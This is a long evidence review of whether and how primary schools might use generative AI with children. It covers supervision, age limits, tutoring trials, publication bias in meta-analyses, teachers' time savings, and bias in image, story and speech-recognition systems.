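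The most common examples of unsafe replies are old. UNICEF reports that Alexa advised a child to put a coin in an electrical socket. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, describes a BBC test in which a mental-health chatbot failed to recognise a report of sexual abuse from a tester posing as a 12-year-old. Both predate today's chatbots, which handle such cases much better, so they are poor evidence of how often chatbots give unsafe replies now, though they still fairly illustrate how bad a single reply can be when a child is too young to dismiss it.

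Some doctors and education experts would wait, citing the precautionary principle, under which the people introducing something new must show that it is safe. They argue that nobody yet knows the long-term effects on children's minds or relationships. "Giving children untested generative AI products based on future potential is dangerous," they write in a report quoted by Fortune (2026). This seems persuasive for five-year-olds, who would lose little from a delay of two or three years. But if the rule applied throughout school, it could never be met, because nobody can observe long-term effects in children who aren't allowed to use generative AI.

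### The case for starting early, with an adult

Supporters of guided use reply that waiting isn't realistic. Robert Grundmeier, lead author of a review by researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026), told The Inquirer (2026) that children meet AI "at incredibly young ages, well before they have a smartphone". But exposure alone doesn't teach them to use it well. In *Generative AI in the classroom*, Lovatt, who trains primary teachers at St Mary's University in London, criticises the idea of the "digital native", the child who supposedly understands technology because she grew up with it. Teachers who believe in digital natives don't teach the skills, and pupils with no access at home fall further behind. Lovatt wants teachers to demonstrate the tools in class and discuss them with pupils.

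Others favor guidance over prohibition, though their arguments are not particularly about young children. Hari Subramonyam of the Stanford Graduate School of Education advises adults to sit with children as they use AI tools and ask why they worded a request as they did, rather than ban the tools. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for an American technology think tank, opposes blanket bans and calls for targeted safeguards and parental controls. Flora Mutezigaju of Rwanda's basic education board told The New Times that AI tools can adapt to each child's pace and hold young learners' interest, though she fears that pupils will come to expect instant solutions.

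If pupils are using AI unsupervised at home, that is a strong reason to teach them what it is and where it fails, which a teacher can do on paper or from the front of the class. Children also see gambling adverts at home, and schools respond with lessons about gambling. To justify giving each child an account, supporters would need to show that pupils can learn something only by using AI.

Pupils need the lessons because they can't doubt an AI answer if they don't know they are reading one. Sara Baldassar, who teaches pupils of about 11 to 14 in Cleveland, told Spichak that they sometimes don't realise the results at the top of a Google search come from AI. The Youth AI Safety Institute rates those search features an "unacceptable risk" as children's default source of answers. Schools that let children search the web are already exposing them to AI answers they may not recognise.

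### What supervision has to do

Guided use assumes that an adult can supply the judgment a child lacks. This gives the adult a specific task for each ability the child is missing.

| Missing ability | What the adult has to do | Can one teacher do it for 30 children? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording a request | Ask what the child means and help her say it | Yes, on one shared screen |
| Reading the answer | Read it aloud, shorten it and explain the words | Yes, on one shared screen |
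| Doubting the answer | Know the subject, spot the error and show how she spotted it | On a shared screen; not on 30 devices |
| Knowing it isn't a person | Say so often, avoid human names and voices, notice a child who confides in it | Partly |
| Thinking first | Have everyone write or say an answer before anybody asks the AI | Yes, as a routine |

Individual use breaks down when children need to doubt an answer. A class of 30 eight-year-olds using an open chatbot gets 30 different answers within a minute, and the teacher can read perhaps three. A restricted tool narrows the range of answers and can require children to try a task first, but it doesn't ensure that an adult is there when a child tells it something worrying. For ages 5 to 8, Common Sense Media's guide likewise accepts shared screen use that a teacher leads and discusses, and says that a child alone with a device should be the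 exception.

If a school follows the guidance, guided use for the youngest pupils looks much like the lesson in which a teacher types the class's ideas for a dragon. Robertson's position is similar. She would keep AI out of the early years, before formal schooling begins, but would allow it in primary schools "very carefully, with the support of a teacher".

### A fixed age or the kind of task

Advice on child development sets a minimum age for using chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots and Your Child* (2026) recommends no chatbots for children aged 5 and under, on the grounds that children that young can't fully tell AI from real people. According to ParentsTogether, the paediatrician Joanna Parga-Belinkie strongly advised on the American Academy of Pediatrics' podcast against letting the youngest children interact with AI bots. Companies' minimum ages are no guide to readiness, since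 they mostly follow privacy law.

Above that age, paediatric advice is vaguer. The Philadelphia review, published in *Pediatrics* in March 2026, describes benefits and risks that vary with age. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI use in children* (2026) summarises the benefits as support for early language and personalised learning, and the risks as mistaking AI for human contact, relying on it for schoolwork and receiving bad mental health advice. It advises parents to supervise actively. Grundmeier said that there is little rigorous research so far and that he hopes later work will allow concrete recommendations. The Digital Wellness Lab's *AI in Early Childhood* found that most existing guidance treats everyone from birth to 17 as one group, which makes it of little use to a teacher of seven-year-olds.

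The most detailed attempt to do better came from the Harvard Graduate School of Education in November 2026. In the Compass Collaborative's *AI Guidance by Age*, a user chooses a role, an age band (6–8 and 9–11 cover most of primary school) and one of ten areas of development, such as numeracy, creativity or relationships. The user then gets a summary of the best uses, a list of ways AI may help or hinder, and advice on assessment (Palmer, 2026, *New AI Learning Matrix Brings Nuance to “Wild West” Moment*). The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Graduate School of Education Launches Initiative To Guide AI Use* (2026) reports that the guidance isn't meant as a set of rules.

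Harvard's team built a library of more than 5,000 papers. AI summarised the relevant ones for each entry, research assistants wrote and checked the text, and senior researchers reviewed it. The team calls every entry "a hypothesis, not a firm finding", and thinks settled evidence may take a decade or more. Because much of the research predates generative AI, it is weaker support for claims about a machine that will talk to a child about anything for as long as she likes than for the claim that five-year-olds learn words through conversation.

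Harvard considers age and area of development together, which in effect rejects a single age for everything, and the experiments also suggest that no single age fits. Six-year-olds can judge a puzzle that they can solve, while many 12-year-olds can't find a false statement on a web page. For pupils above about 7, a better test than age is whether the child could tell if the answer were wrong. An eight-year-old who has just studied the Romans can look for mistakes in a chatbot's account of a Roman kitchen, but shouldn't be learning what a fraction is from it. An 11-year-old can compare an AI summary with a chapter she has read, which is very different from reading the summary instead of the chapter.

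The test is harder to enforce than an age limit because it depends on the judgment of each teacher, who may be busy or keen on technology. A school could reasonably set a minimum age for using a chatbot alone and apply the test to children who have reached it. The minimum age also needs exceptions. Common Sense Media's classroom guide says that suitable technology may look different for pupils with disabilities and tells teachers to follow the child's own plan. Harvard's guidance is less helpful here because this version deals mainly with neurotypical learners.

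## Judging the effect on learning

A ten-year-old who can spot a chatbot's mistakes about the Romans may still learn less from the chatbot than from a book. Researchers have mostly tested generative AI's effect on learning with teenagers and undergraduates, so a primary school has to decide how far the findings apply to its own pupils.

The best survey of these tests is *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, which Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published in November 2026. They identified 52 studies that could show cause and effect from a collection of 1,686 papers on AI and schooling. Most are randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use a tool or go without, so a later difference in scores probably comes from the tool. The collection is growing fast, and an earlier edition by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 such studies, none of them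 about American schoolchildren's own use of AI.

### How it could help

The boldest claim for generative AI is that it could tutor each child. An adult sitting with one child can see which step of a subtraction went wrong, ask about it and wait for an answer, but few schools can afford that for everyone. Older tutoring software imitates part of this by choosing from questions and messages that people wrote in advance, so it can't answer a question the writers didn't foresee. Generative AI composes its own replies, so it can comment on a sentence the child has just written, or explain borrowing in a third way when two explanations have failed.

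Mary Burns is wary of AI in schools generally but hopeful about its use in tutoring. In *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (2026), she argues that pupils who would hide their confusion from classmates will admit it to patient software. She relies on four randomised trials, all favourable. One took place in a Harvard physics course, another involved British pupils aged 13 to 15, and in a third the AI advised human tutors instead of talking to children. She also thinks that the best arrangement keeps a teacher involved, and that many products sold as "personalised" only let pupils go through the same material at different speeds.

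Supporters hope for accessible lessons and creative work. They also say that a teacher who spends less time writing worksheets has more time for pupils, and that children should get used to AI early because they will need it as adults.

The claim about creative work rests mostly on evidence of enjoyment, as in the AskArt trial, and enjoyment is a poor guide to learning. In one trial on Stanford's list, 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Pupils understood and remembered least when they used only the chatbot, yet they preferred it and thought it more helpful.

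The claim about later life is hard to test, because nobody has followed young users into adulthood. One trial suggests that skill matters, since American undergraduates who were better at wording requests and checking the answers learned more from ChatGPT. But checking an answer depends heavily on knowing the subject. A five-year-old who starts school in 2026 won't look for a job until about 2040, when knowing how to word requests to a 2026 chatbot will probably be of no use to her.

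### How it could do harm

The main fear is cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do some of the thinking. This is a problem when the software does the work that pupils are meant to practise in the lesson. A class planning a party can use a calculator to add up the cost, because the lesson is about planning.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) explain in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* how AI can help or harm learning. A student writing an essay learns by reading about the topic and by writing about it. AI that explains the topic helps her learn more from the reading. If AI writes the essay for her, the essay's quality no longer depends on her effort, so she has less reason to try and learns less from both reading and writing.

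In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. About half could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others, a gain that would lift an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead. Students who had used AI mainly to explain things kept their lead, while those who had used it mainly to write had handed in better essays but showed no such advantage when they wrote unaided.

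That last comparison is weak. Only 9% of the AI users, fewer than ten students, mainly had the AI write for them. They chose to use it that way, so they may have been less interested from the start. The finding that undergraduates with an ordinary chatbot learned more than those without one is better supported.

Primary pupils are in a different position, though, because they would be giving a chatbot work they haven't yet learned to do themselves. A seven-year-old writes about her weekend to learn to write, and if a chatbot writes the piece for her, she misses that practice.

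Studies of older students show that offloading can harm learning. In a trial of 85 Brazilian undergraduates, those who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Another study compared 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an American maths program, before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on harder-to-paste problems with graphs. In supervised tests, the odds of a right answer on the easily pasted problems fell by about 25% relative to those with graphs.

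The ALEKS data include students as young as ten, but only the older students cut their time. The study is good evidence about teenagers doing homework, but it gives no sign that ten-year-olds also cut their time.

### The trials with older pupils

Six studies come closest to what a school might actually do, and all of them involved pupils of 11 or over.

| Study | Ages | What pupils used | Result |
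|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | High school | An open GPT-4 chatbot, or a version that gave hints | 17% lower exam scores with the open chatbot; about no change with the hints |
| Google and Eedi, UK | 13–15 | A maths tutor whose messages a human checked | 66.2% solved the next topic's first problem, against 60.7% with human tutors |
| Sierra Leone | About 13 and over | Gemini, in pairs, in lessons that a teacher ran | +0.26 SD in maths after eight weeks |
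| Khanmigo, Tennessee | About 11–14 | An AI tutor inside the Khan Academy maths site | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| 20 US middle schools | About 11–14 | A maths practice program with or without an AI tutor | No overall gain on a later test |
| Coursemojo, US | 11–12 | A reading and writing tool that asks questions and gives feedback | Higher state test scores, but no random assignment |

Opponents cite the Turkish trial most. About a thousand pupils practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Those who used an open chatbot got better practice grades, but in a later exam without it they did worse than pupils who had practised without a chatbot. Pupils who used a second version, which followed guidance from teachers and withheld answers, did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without one.

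England's product standards, under which products should give hints before answers, fit that result. Other trials don't support the rule so clearly. Among 199 American college students, those who got the right answer and an explanation at once did better than those who first got encouragement and hints from the AI. Among 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 (about 12 to 15), a chatbot with added prompts about study strategies did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. Walker and colleagues suggest that the Turkish version worked because teachers had supplied its guidance. If they are right, a school should ask whether a product gives hints and who wrote them.

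In the British trial, 165 pupils worked on Eedi, a maths platform, and got help when they answered a question wrongly. The help, assigned at random, was a written hint, a human tutor in a chat window, or an AI model whose messages a human tutor could edit. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google and Eedi, 2025) reports only five factual errors and nothing harmful in the AI's 3,617 drafts. On the next topic, the AI led the human tutors by 5.5 points, but this lead is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Both kinds of tutoring beat the written hints.

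Tutors rewrote about a quarter of the AI's messages, most often because it was asking more questions than the pupil would tolerate. One tutor described pupils who already had the answer and wanted to leave while the AI was still asking them why. Eight-year-olds are unlikely to be more patient, and when a primary classroom uses a restricted tool, usually nobody reads its messages before pupils see them.

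The gain in Sierra Leone would lift an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, which is a lot for eight weeks, and stronger pupils gained most. But pupils also worked in pairs towards goals their teachers set, and then discussed the work as a class, so the trial tested a whole way of teaching that included Gemini.

The Tennessee trial is more like what happens when a district buys a product. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 schools for two years and found gains much like those from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly every pupil tried the tutor, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question.

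Oreopoulos also worked on the trial in 20 American middle schools, which best isolates the effect of the AI because everyone had the same practice program and only some had the tutor. Its 6,997 pupils did fewer questions when they had the tutor, because the conversations took time, and they scored no better overall on a later test. The tutor helped only with one item they had practised, and only where the program required three correct answers in a row before they could move on.

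Google ran the British trial with Eedi and the Sierra Leone trial with a partner, and its models did well in both. Its charitable arm also helped to pay for Stanford's review. Google's involvement doesn't make the trial results wrong, but Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reasonably warns in the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* that technology companies may become the main source of trusted evidence because so much academic work is poor.

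### The trials with primary pupils

None of the 42 studies of learners' own use on Stanford's list tested only children under 11. One, the ALEKS study, included some ten-year-olds. Among the studies of teachers' use, a Turkish trial included pupils from about age 10, and two American trials covered ages 5 to 18, with no figure for how many pupils were young. The youngest learners listed as gaining from using the software themselves were the 11- and 12-year-olds who used Coursemojo.

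Stanford SCALE's *Elementary (PK5)* page listed 405 papers on children up to about 11 in December 2026, but very few test cause and effect. Chris Agnew, one of the Stanford reviewers, said in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that there is very little research on the years before school.

The most direct evidence on primary classrooms is missing from the list of 52. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised trials of an AI reading platform in two American districts, where more than 80% of the children came from poor families. In the first, 174 children in grades 1 to 5 (ages 6 to 11) used it at five after-school sites. In the second, 181 children in grades 1 to 3 (ages 6 to 9) used it during the school day at two schools.

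Every child had access to the platform. Children were randomly assigned to work on it alone or in a group of two to five with a human helper, who was either a member of the after-school staff or a middle school pupil with good English marks. In each session, the helpers talked with the children for ten minutes, supervised 15 minutes on the platform, and ended with a few minutes of reflection. They didn't teach reading. Children working alone were supposed to use the platform for the full half hour, at least twice a week.

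| | After school, ages 6–11 | School day, ages 6–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Children working alone who ever used it | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Average use alone, minutes a week | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of the recommended 30 minutes | 7% | 17% |
| Average use with a helper, minutes a week | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Share of the recommended 30 minutes | 11% | 32% |
| Extra use with a helper, whole trial | 22 minutes | 98 minutes |

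The 30 minutes is what the platform's supplier says children typically need before their reading starts to benefit. Children working alone fell far short of it because in most weeks they didn't log in at all. The trials lasted 14 to 31 weeks, and on average these children used the platform in only four or five of them.

Helpers raised the number of stories children read by 71% in one district and 80% in the other, although they also took up half of each session. The other children had read few stories, so these large percentages represent small increases. In the after-school district, the rise was from about one story every three and a half weeks to one every two weeks. Reading scores didn't improve. In both districts, the children with helpers scored slightly lower than the others, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

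These trials can't show whether the platform teaches reading, because no group went without it and few children used it enough to tell. They do show that an account and a slot in the timetable aren't enough to get six-year-olds to practise. A platform that needs an adult beside every few children also loses much of its advantage over a human tutor, since the adult could listen to them read instead.

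Use varied considerably between schools. At one, children working alone averaged 18.3 minutes a week, so some ordinary schools can get closer to the recommended amount. Finding out what that school did would be worthwhile.

A trial in Ghana had a more encouraging result. About a thousand pupils in grades 3 to 9 (roughly ages 8 to 15) used Rori, a maths chatbot on WhatsApp, for two short sessions a week during study time. According to EdTech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation*, they finished 0.36 standard deviations ahead of their peers. Rori gives a hint after a wrong answer and a worked solution only if the pupil is still stuck. The trial covered only eleven schools, and the figure combines results for eight-year-olds and teenagers. The extra practice may explain much of the gain, since a worksheet in the same study period might have helped too.

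The strongest evidence that software can teach primary pupils comes from Maths-Whizz, an older kind of tutoring program that doesn't use generative AI. It sets each child exercises to suit what they can already do. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 63 English schools with 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5 (ages 6 to 10). The schools encouraged pupils to use it for 45 to 60 minutes a week on top of normal maths lessons.

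In every school, some year groups used the program and others didn't, so no school had to go without it. Each school was randomly assigned which year groups would use it. Pupils who used Maths-Whizz made one extra month's progress on average, and those eligible for free school meals made two. Pupils also reported slightly more confidence in maths and slightly more enjoyment of it.

A gain of one month is modest for most of an hour a week, and the extra maths time may account for some of it. But the trial was large and independent, with children of the right age, and no trial of a generative tool for this age group is comparable. Schools can therefore already get software that adjusts sums to each child without generative AI, and the supplier of a generative product needs to show what the conversation adds.

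### Why 39 favourable reviews prove little

A head teacher searching for evidence may well find much more positive results. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect, and normally deserves more trust than any single study. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, counted 39 meta-analyses on AI in education, all of which reported substantial benefits.

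Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them. He found impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. Some of the underlying studies cited work on generative AI from before the public could use it. Others made unfair comparisons. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another study measured how anxious students felt after chatting with a bot rather than how much they learned.

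The audit also suggests that the reviews all agree because of publication bias. In two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education that O'Neill examined, journals asked specifically for work on its benefits. Researchers who found no effect had less reason to submit, and a meta-analysis can't include a study that nobody published. Because the reviews draw on the same literature, they aren't 39 separate confirmations.

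Justin Reich of MIT, who hosted a webinar on the audit, said that all the meta-analyses are flawed. O'Neill's audit alone doesn't establish that, because he left out 25 of them. In a separate, broader analysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues gathered 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and corrected for publication bias. The correction reduced the average effect to 0.196 SD, about a third of its original size, with a plausible range that extended down to zero.

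They also estimated that a new study might find anything from −1.5 SD to +1.9 SD, which ranges from a very large loss in learning to a very large gain. A school can learn almost nothing about the product it is considering from an average of results that vary this much. Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, compared pooling every use of AI to asking whether maths education works, when the answer depends on what the teacher does.

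One of the 39, published in the journal *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* in May 2025, drew on 51 studies and concluded that ChatGPT had a "large positive" effect on performance. Its publisher, Springer Nature, withdrew it on 22 April 2026, after hundreds of other papers had cited it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

*The impact of GenAI on learning outcomes* (2025), another meta-analysis, reported stronger effects in primary and secondary schools than elsewhere. Primary schools should be especially careful with this finding, which a salesperson could easily quote. The paper also reported stronger effects in short studies with few participants, which often means that small studies were published only when they found large effects.

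*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold, 2026), a more careful meta-analysis, covers generative AI in maths and adds new studies as they appear. Its September 2026 version gives an average gain of 0.57 SD. That is twice the gain in Sierra Leone and about eight times the yearly gain in Tennessee, so I would trust the big trials over the average.

### Teachers' time

There is better evidence for use by teachers. In a trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools, some used ChatGPT for ten weeks, with a guide, to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. They saved 25 minutes a week, or 31% of their preparation time, and their lesson plans were as good as the other teachers'. Over a 39-week school year, that would save about 16 hours.

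Primary teachers might save more time, because they prepare nearly every subject, or less, because much of their preparation is cutting things out and deciding who sits together. The trial doesn't show which. *Lessons That Are Shaping Our 2026 Learning Agenda*, written for education funders, likewise reports that the evidence most consistently supports using AI for planning and administration, and is far less conclusive about what elementary pupils gain from using it themselves.

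Pupils can be worse off even when only their teacher uses AI. A trial in Türkiye gave some of 193 teachers a chatbot to help with their work for a semester, while the rest carried on as usual. Nobody told the pupils, who were about 10 or older. Those whose teachers had the chatbot became less motivated and less confident. Their average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce materials, which they accepted with few changes. This could be offloading by teachers, but the trial didn't test whether the largely unedited materials caused the losses.

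A trial of Tutor CoPilot, which covered 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils in schools with many poor families, had the opposite result. During live maths sessions, the AI suggested to the tutor what to say next. The share of pupils who mastered each topic was 4 to 14 percentage points higher with the tool. The pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained most, whereas the other tool harmed pupils taught by weaker adults.

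Tutor CoPilot advised an adult about a particular child who was there to respond, while the Turkish chatbot mostly supplied finished materials. If that explains their different results, a primary teacher has better reason to ask AI for three ways to explain place value than for a complete lesson on it. By the same reasoning, the worksheet about buses is fine as long as the teacher actually throws out the bad problems.

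Saving teachers time on marking and monitoring doesn't always help pupils learn. A program that summarised pupils' assignments for 874 American teachers led the pupils to start and finish more of their work, but their scores didn't rise.

### Disabled pupils and pupils new to the language

None of the 52 studies on Stanford's list tests a tool made for disabled pupils or for pupils still learning the language of the classroom, even though supporters often mention help for these pupils as a benefit. Walker and colleagues say their update adds little on whether AI narrows or widens gaps between pupils.

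Some uses don't need a trial. If a child has just arrived from Ukraine and the instructions for a science experiment are in English, a translation lets her do the experiment, and a teacher can see that day whether it worked. A spoken description of a diagram lets a blind pupil take part in a discussion that he would otherwise miss. The school still needs someone to check the translation or the description, and should ask whether older software that reads text aloud and turns speech into writing would do as well.

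Claims that AI will improve these pupils' reading or English do need trials. The same feature can remove a barrier in one lesson and do the child's work in the next. Reading a history page aloud to a nine-year-old with dyslexia helps him learn history, but in a reading lesson it takes away the practice the lesson is meant to give him. So a school can't approve or reject a tool for him once and for all. His teacher and whoever plans his support have to decide lesson by lesson.

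The one relevant finding from primary classrooms is discouraging. In Robinson's trials, the children who used the reading platform were less likely to receive special education and more likely to be high achievers already. All the children were originally supposed to take part, though some teachers may have had good reasons to excuse particular ones. This uneven use also makes it hard to judge the effect on learning from usage records. Stanford SCALE's *Systematic Review* summarises a study in which each ten extra objectives a child completed in a digital reading tutor went with a gain of 3.15 percentile points. If stronger readers are the ones who log in, they would have pulled ahead without the tutor.

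In the Maths-Whizz trial, pupils on free school meals gained more than the rest, so this isn't inevitable. But free school meals are a sign of poverty, not disability, and the program didn't use generative AI.

### From teenagers to seven-year-olds

Some of these results are more likely than others to hold for younger children. The finding that pupils seldom ask an AI tutor for help probably holds for them. Pupils aged 11 to 14 in Tennessee didn't ask, although they could read and type and had just got a question wrong. Younger children find it harder to put a question into words and are worse at noticing when they need help. The two reading trials suggest the same.

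The gains transfer less well to younger children. The undergraduates who learned from ChatGPT could read a long explanation and judge it. The pupils in Sierra Leone had a teacher who set the goals and led a discussion, and those in the British trial had a tutor who checked every message. A primary school that uses the software without a teacher or tutor in such a role shouldn't expect the same gains. With one, its oldest pupils might make similar gains, but no trial has tested this.

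The harm from offloading is harder to judge at primary age. A six-year-old can't paste her homework into a chatbot, so the damage that the ALEKS and Turkish studies found is less likely at her age, unless the chatbot lets her ask for the answer aloud. By 10 or 11, many pupils can do what the teenagers did. Primary pupils are also learning more basic skills than the teenagers were, and a child who skips reading practice may struggle in every subject, not just one.

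Nobody knows how long these effects on learning last. The longest follow-ups among the newer trials of learning gains on Stanford's list run from a few days to a few weeks, whereas primary education is meant to benefit children for years.

Walker and colleagues advise schools to test whether specific tools achieve the goal they bought them for. A group of primary schools could do this cheaply by using the Maths-Whizz design. Some schools, perhaps chosen by lot, would give a tool to Years 3 and 5 for two terms, and the others would give it to Years 4 and 6. Every pupil would take the same test at the start and the end, without the tool, and the schools would record how many minutes each child used it. A single school could at least record the minutes, since a child who averages two a week is getting very little tutoring.

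## Testing for discrimination

A tool can help most of a class but work badly for a few children, and an average score won't reveal it. A reading tutor that kept wrongly correcting the only two pupils with Nigerian accents could still produce a good average score for a class of 30. Schools have to check for this separately, because the learning trials mostly report averages and approval processes such as New York City's don't yet test for it.

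### How unequal treatment gets into a system

The most familiar source of bias is the training data. If most of the captioned photographs of scientists used to train an image generator show men, it learns to associate the word "scientist" with men. If a speech recogniser is trained mostly on recordings of adults, it will probably make more mistakes with children.

The people who label the data can add to the problem. Suppose a company pays listeners to mark words that children misread, and a Spanish-speaking six-year-old reads "jam" as "ham" because a Spanish j sounds much like an English h. If the listener marks an error, the software learns to treat a Spanish accent as bad reading.

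Image generators also fill in details that a request leaves out. If a child types "draw a scientist", the generator adds a sex and a skin colour, usually ones that were common in its training data. It may do so almost every time, so a group that was only a majority in the data can appear in nearly every picture.

Teachers may include details in a request to a chatbot that shouldn't matter. Sparks (2026) explains in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* that a teacher can ignore a pupil's Spanish-sounding name when marking an essay, but the language model behind a chatbot treats everything in the request as relevant.

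### Pictures and stories

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of free image generators. They asked each version for pictures of people in 20 jobs, using five wordings such as "a photo of a scientist", and collected 8,000 pictures. Face-analysis software sorted the people into men and women. Its labels matched a researcher's on 48 of the 50 pictures checked by eye.

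Men appeared in 76% of the pictures. Women hold about 48% of American science jobs but made up 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the version. The 48% includes fields as different as physics (about 20% women) and psychology (about 75%), so if a generator drew physicists when asked for scientists, it would be accurate for most of them to be men, though not 99%.

About three-quarters of American schoolteachers are women, yet at least 76% of the teachers drawn by three of the four versions were men. Those versions seem to draw a person as a man by default, since their pictures matched neither the workforce nor the usual stereotype of a teacher.

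Image generators differ in which gender they draw by default for a given job. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) collected 50 pictures for each of 30 jobs, and three of the four models drew mostly male scientists. The exception was DALL-E 3, which is from the same family as the generator used in the Chinese art lessons. Over all 30 jobs, however, no model was clearly less biased than the rest.

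Most schools don't have Stable Diffusion. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two image generators closer to what a pupil might use, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available that January. He gave each generator four descriptions, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each, producing 3,200 pictures in total. More than 96% showed people whom the analysis classed as white. Google's generator drew mostly women and OpenAI's mostly men, so a school can't assume that gender bias runs in the same direction in every product.

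Bias is harder to measure in stories. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that an older OpenAI model described female characters mainly by their looks and gave male characters more power. AI-written bedtime stories also showed little variety in the characters' ethnicity and wealth. Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI's Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* describes AI-written texts in which characters named Jamal and Carlos were almost always helpless and a character named Sarah rescued them.

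*Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examines how stories written by AI models vary with the child they are for. A parent or teacher who asks for a story "for my daughter" has not said whether she likes astronomy or animals, but the models still changed their emphasis with the child's gender, repeatedly linking some children to particular possibilities. The paper also cites research that found no significant correlation between standard bias tests and the bias in longer writing, including bedtime stories. So if a supplier says its model scored well on a bias benchmark, a school still knows little about the stories its pupils will get.

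None of these studies measured how the pictures or stories affect children. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) raises the concern that repeated exposure may shape young children's ideas about gender, which is plausible. One picture of a male scientist does no harm, but a school that uses the same generator for every worksheet and display might want to know that nearly all the scientists it produces are men.

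### A reading tutor that mishears

Researchers judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, misses or adds, as a percentage of the words the person said. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) recounts the best-known finding on accents, from 2020. Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems on more than 2,000 matched recordings and found roughly double the error rate for speakers of African American English, even when the words were the same. Accent and age can also combine to raise error rates. The Learning Agency's *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle With Children's Voices* reports 2023 results in which Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, got about 7% of words wrong when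 American children read aloud and nearly 80% when German children spoke English.

Later tests still find large gaps for some children. In *Arabic Little STT* (2025), the best version of Whisper had an error rate of 66% with Arabic-speaking children. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) adapted a speech recogniser for a reading app in Bambara, a language spoken in Mali. This cut the error rate for under-tens from 56% to 29%, but theirs was still the highest of any age group, and every child who tried the app in the classroom trials was 10 or older. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found higher error rates for children with more severe autism-related behaviours, both above and below age 8.

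The gap in error rates between children's and adults' voices is sometimes small, and it depends a good deal on the recordings and the software. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes one set of recordings in which the error rates were 15.0% for children and 14.7% for adults, and another in which they were 18% for children aged 3 to 5 and 12% for adults.

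These systems all try to transcribe whatever a person says, whereas reading-tutor software starts with the sentence the child is meant to read. Amira Learning's *Delivering Equity* (2026) argues that this difference protects children with accents, because its software only has to decide whether the child has read each word correctly. The company says it gave extra weight to Black, Latino and English-learning pupils in its training data, and told its labellers not to count consistent features of an accent, such as a Spanish speaker's h for j, as mistakes. That instruction, if followed, directly addresses the "jam" problem.

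The results look good on the whole. In the company's figures for ages 5 to 8, agreement between Amira and human scorers ranges from 0.91 to 0.98 across racial groups, with no pattern of lower scores for Black or Hispanic children. In a Texas district in spring 2026, Amira and human scorers agreed on 96.9% of more than 301,000 words. For children whose first language wasn't English the figure was 95.8%, so disagreements were about a third more common than in the whole group.

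Software can agree with a teacher on nearly every word and still overcount a child's mistakes by a wide margin, because children read most words correctly. Suppose a child reads 100 words and misreads four. The software catches all four but wrongly flags three others. It agrees with the teacher on 97% of the words, yet it reports seven mistakes instead of four. *Speech Enabled Reading Fluency Assessment*, a validation study of a different reading test, found that the software somewhat overestimated how many mistakes readers made.

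Two of the company's other arguments are weaker than it suggests. It says that bias would show up in a standard statistical test, which checks whether a question is harder for one group than for another with the same overall ability. But if the software misheard a group on every question, that group's measured ability would fall too, and the test could miss the bias. The company also points out that Amira flagged 26% fewer English learners in New Mexico than the previous test did. Amira may have understood their speech better, or it may have missed children who needed help.

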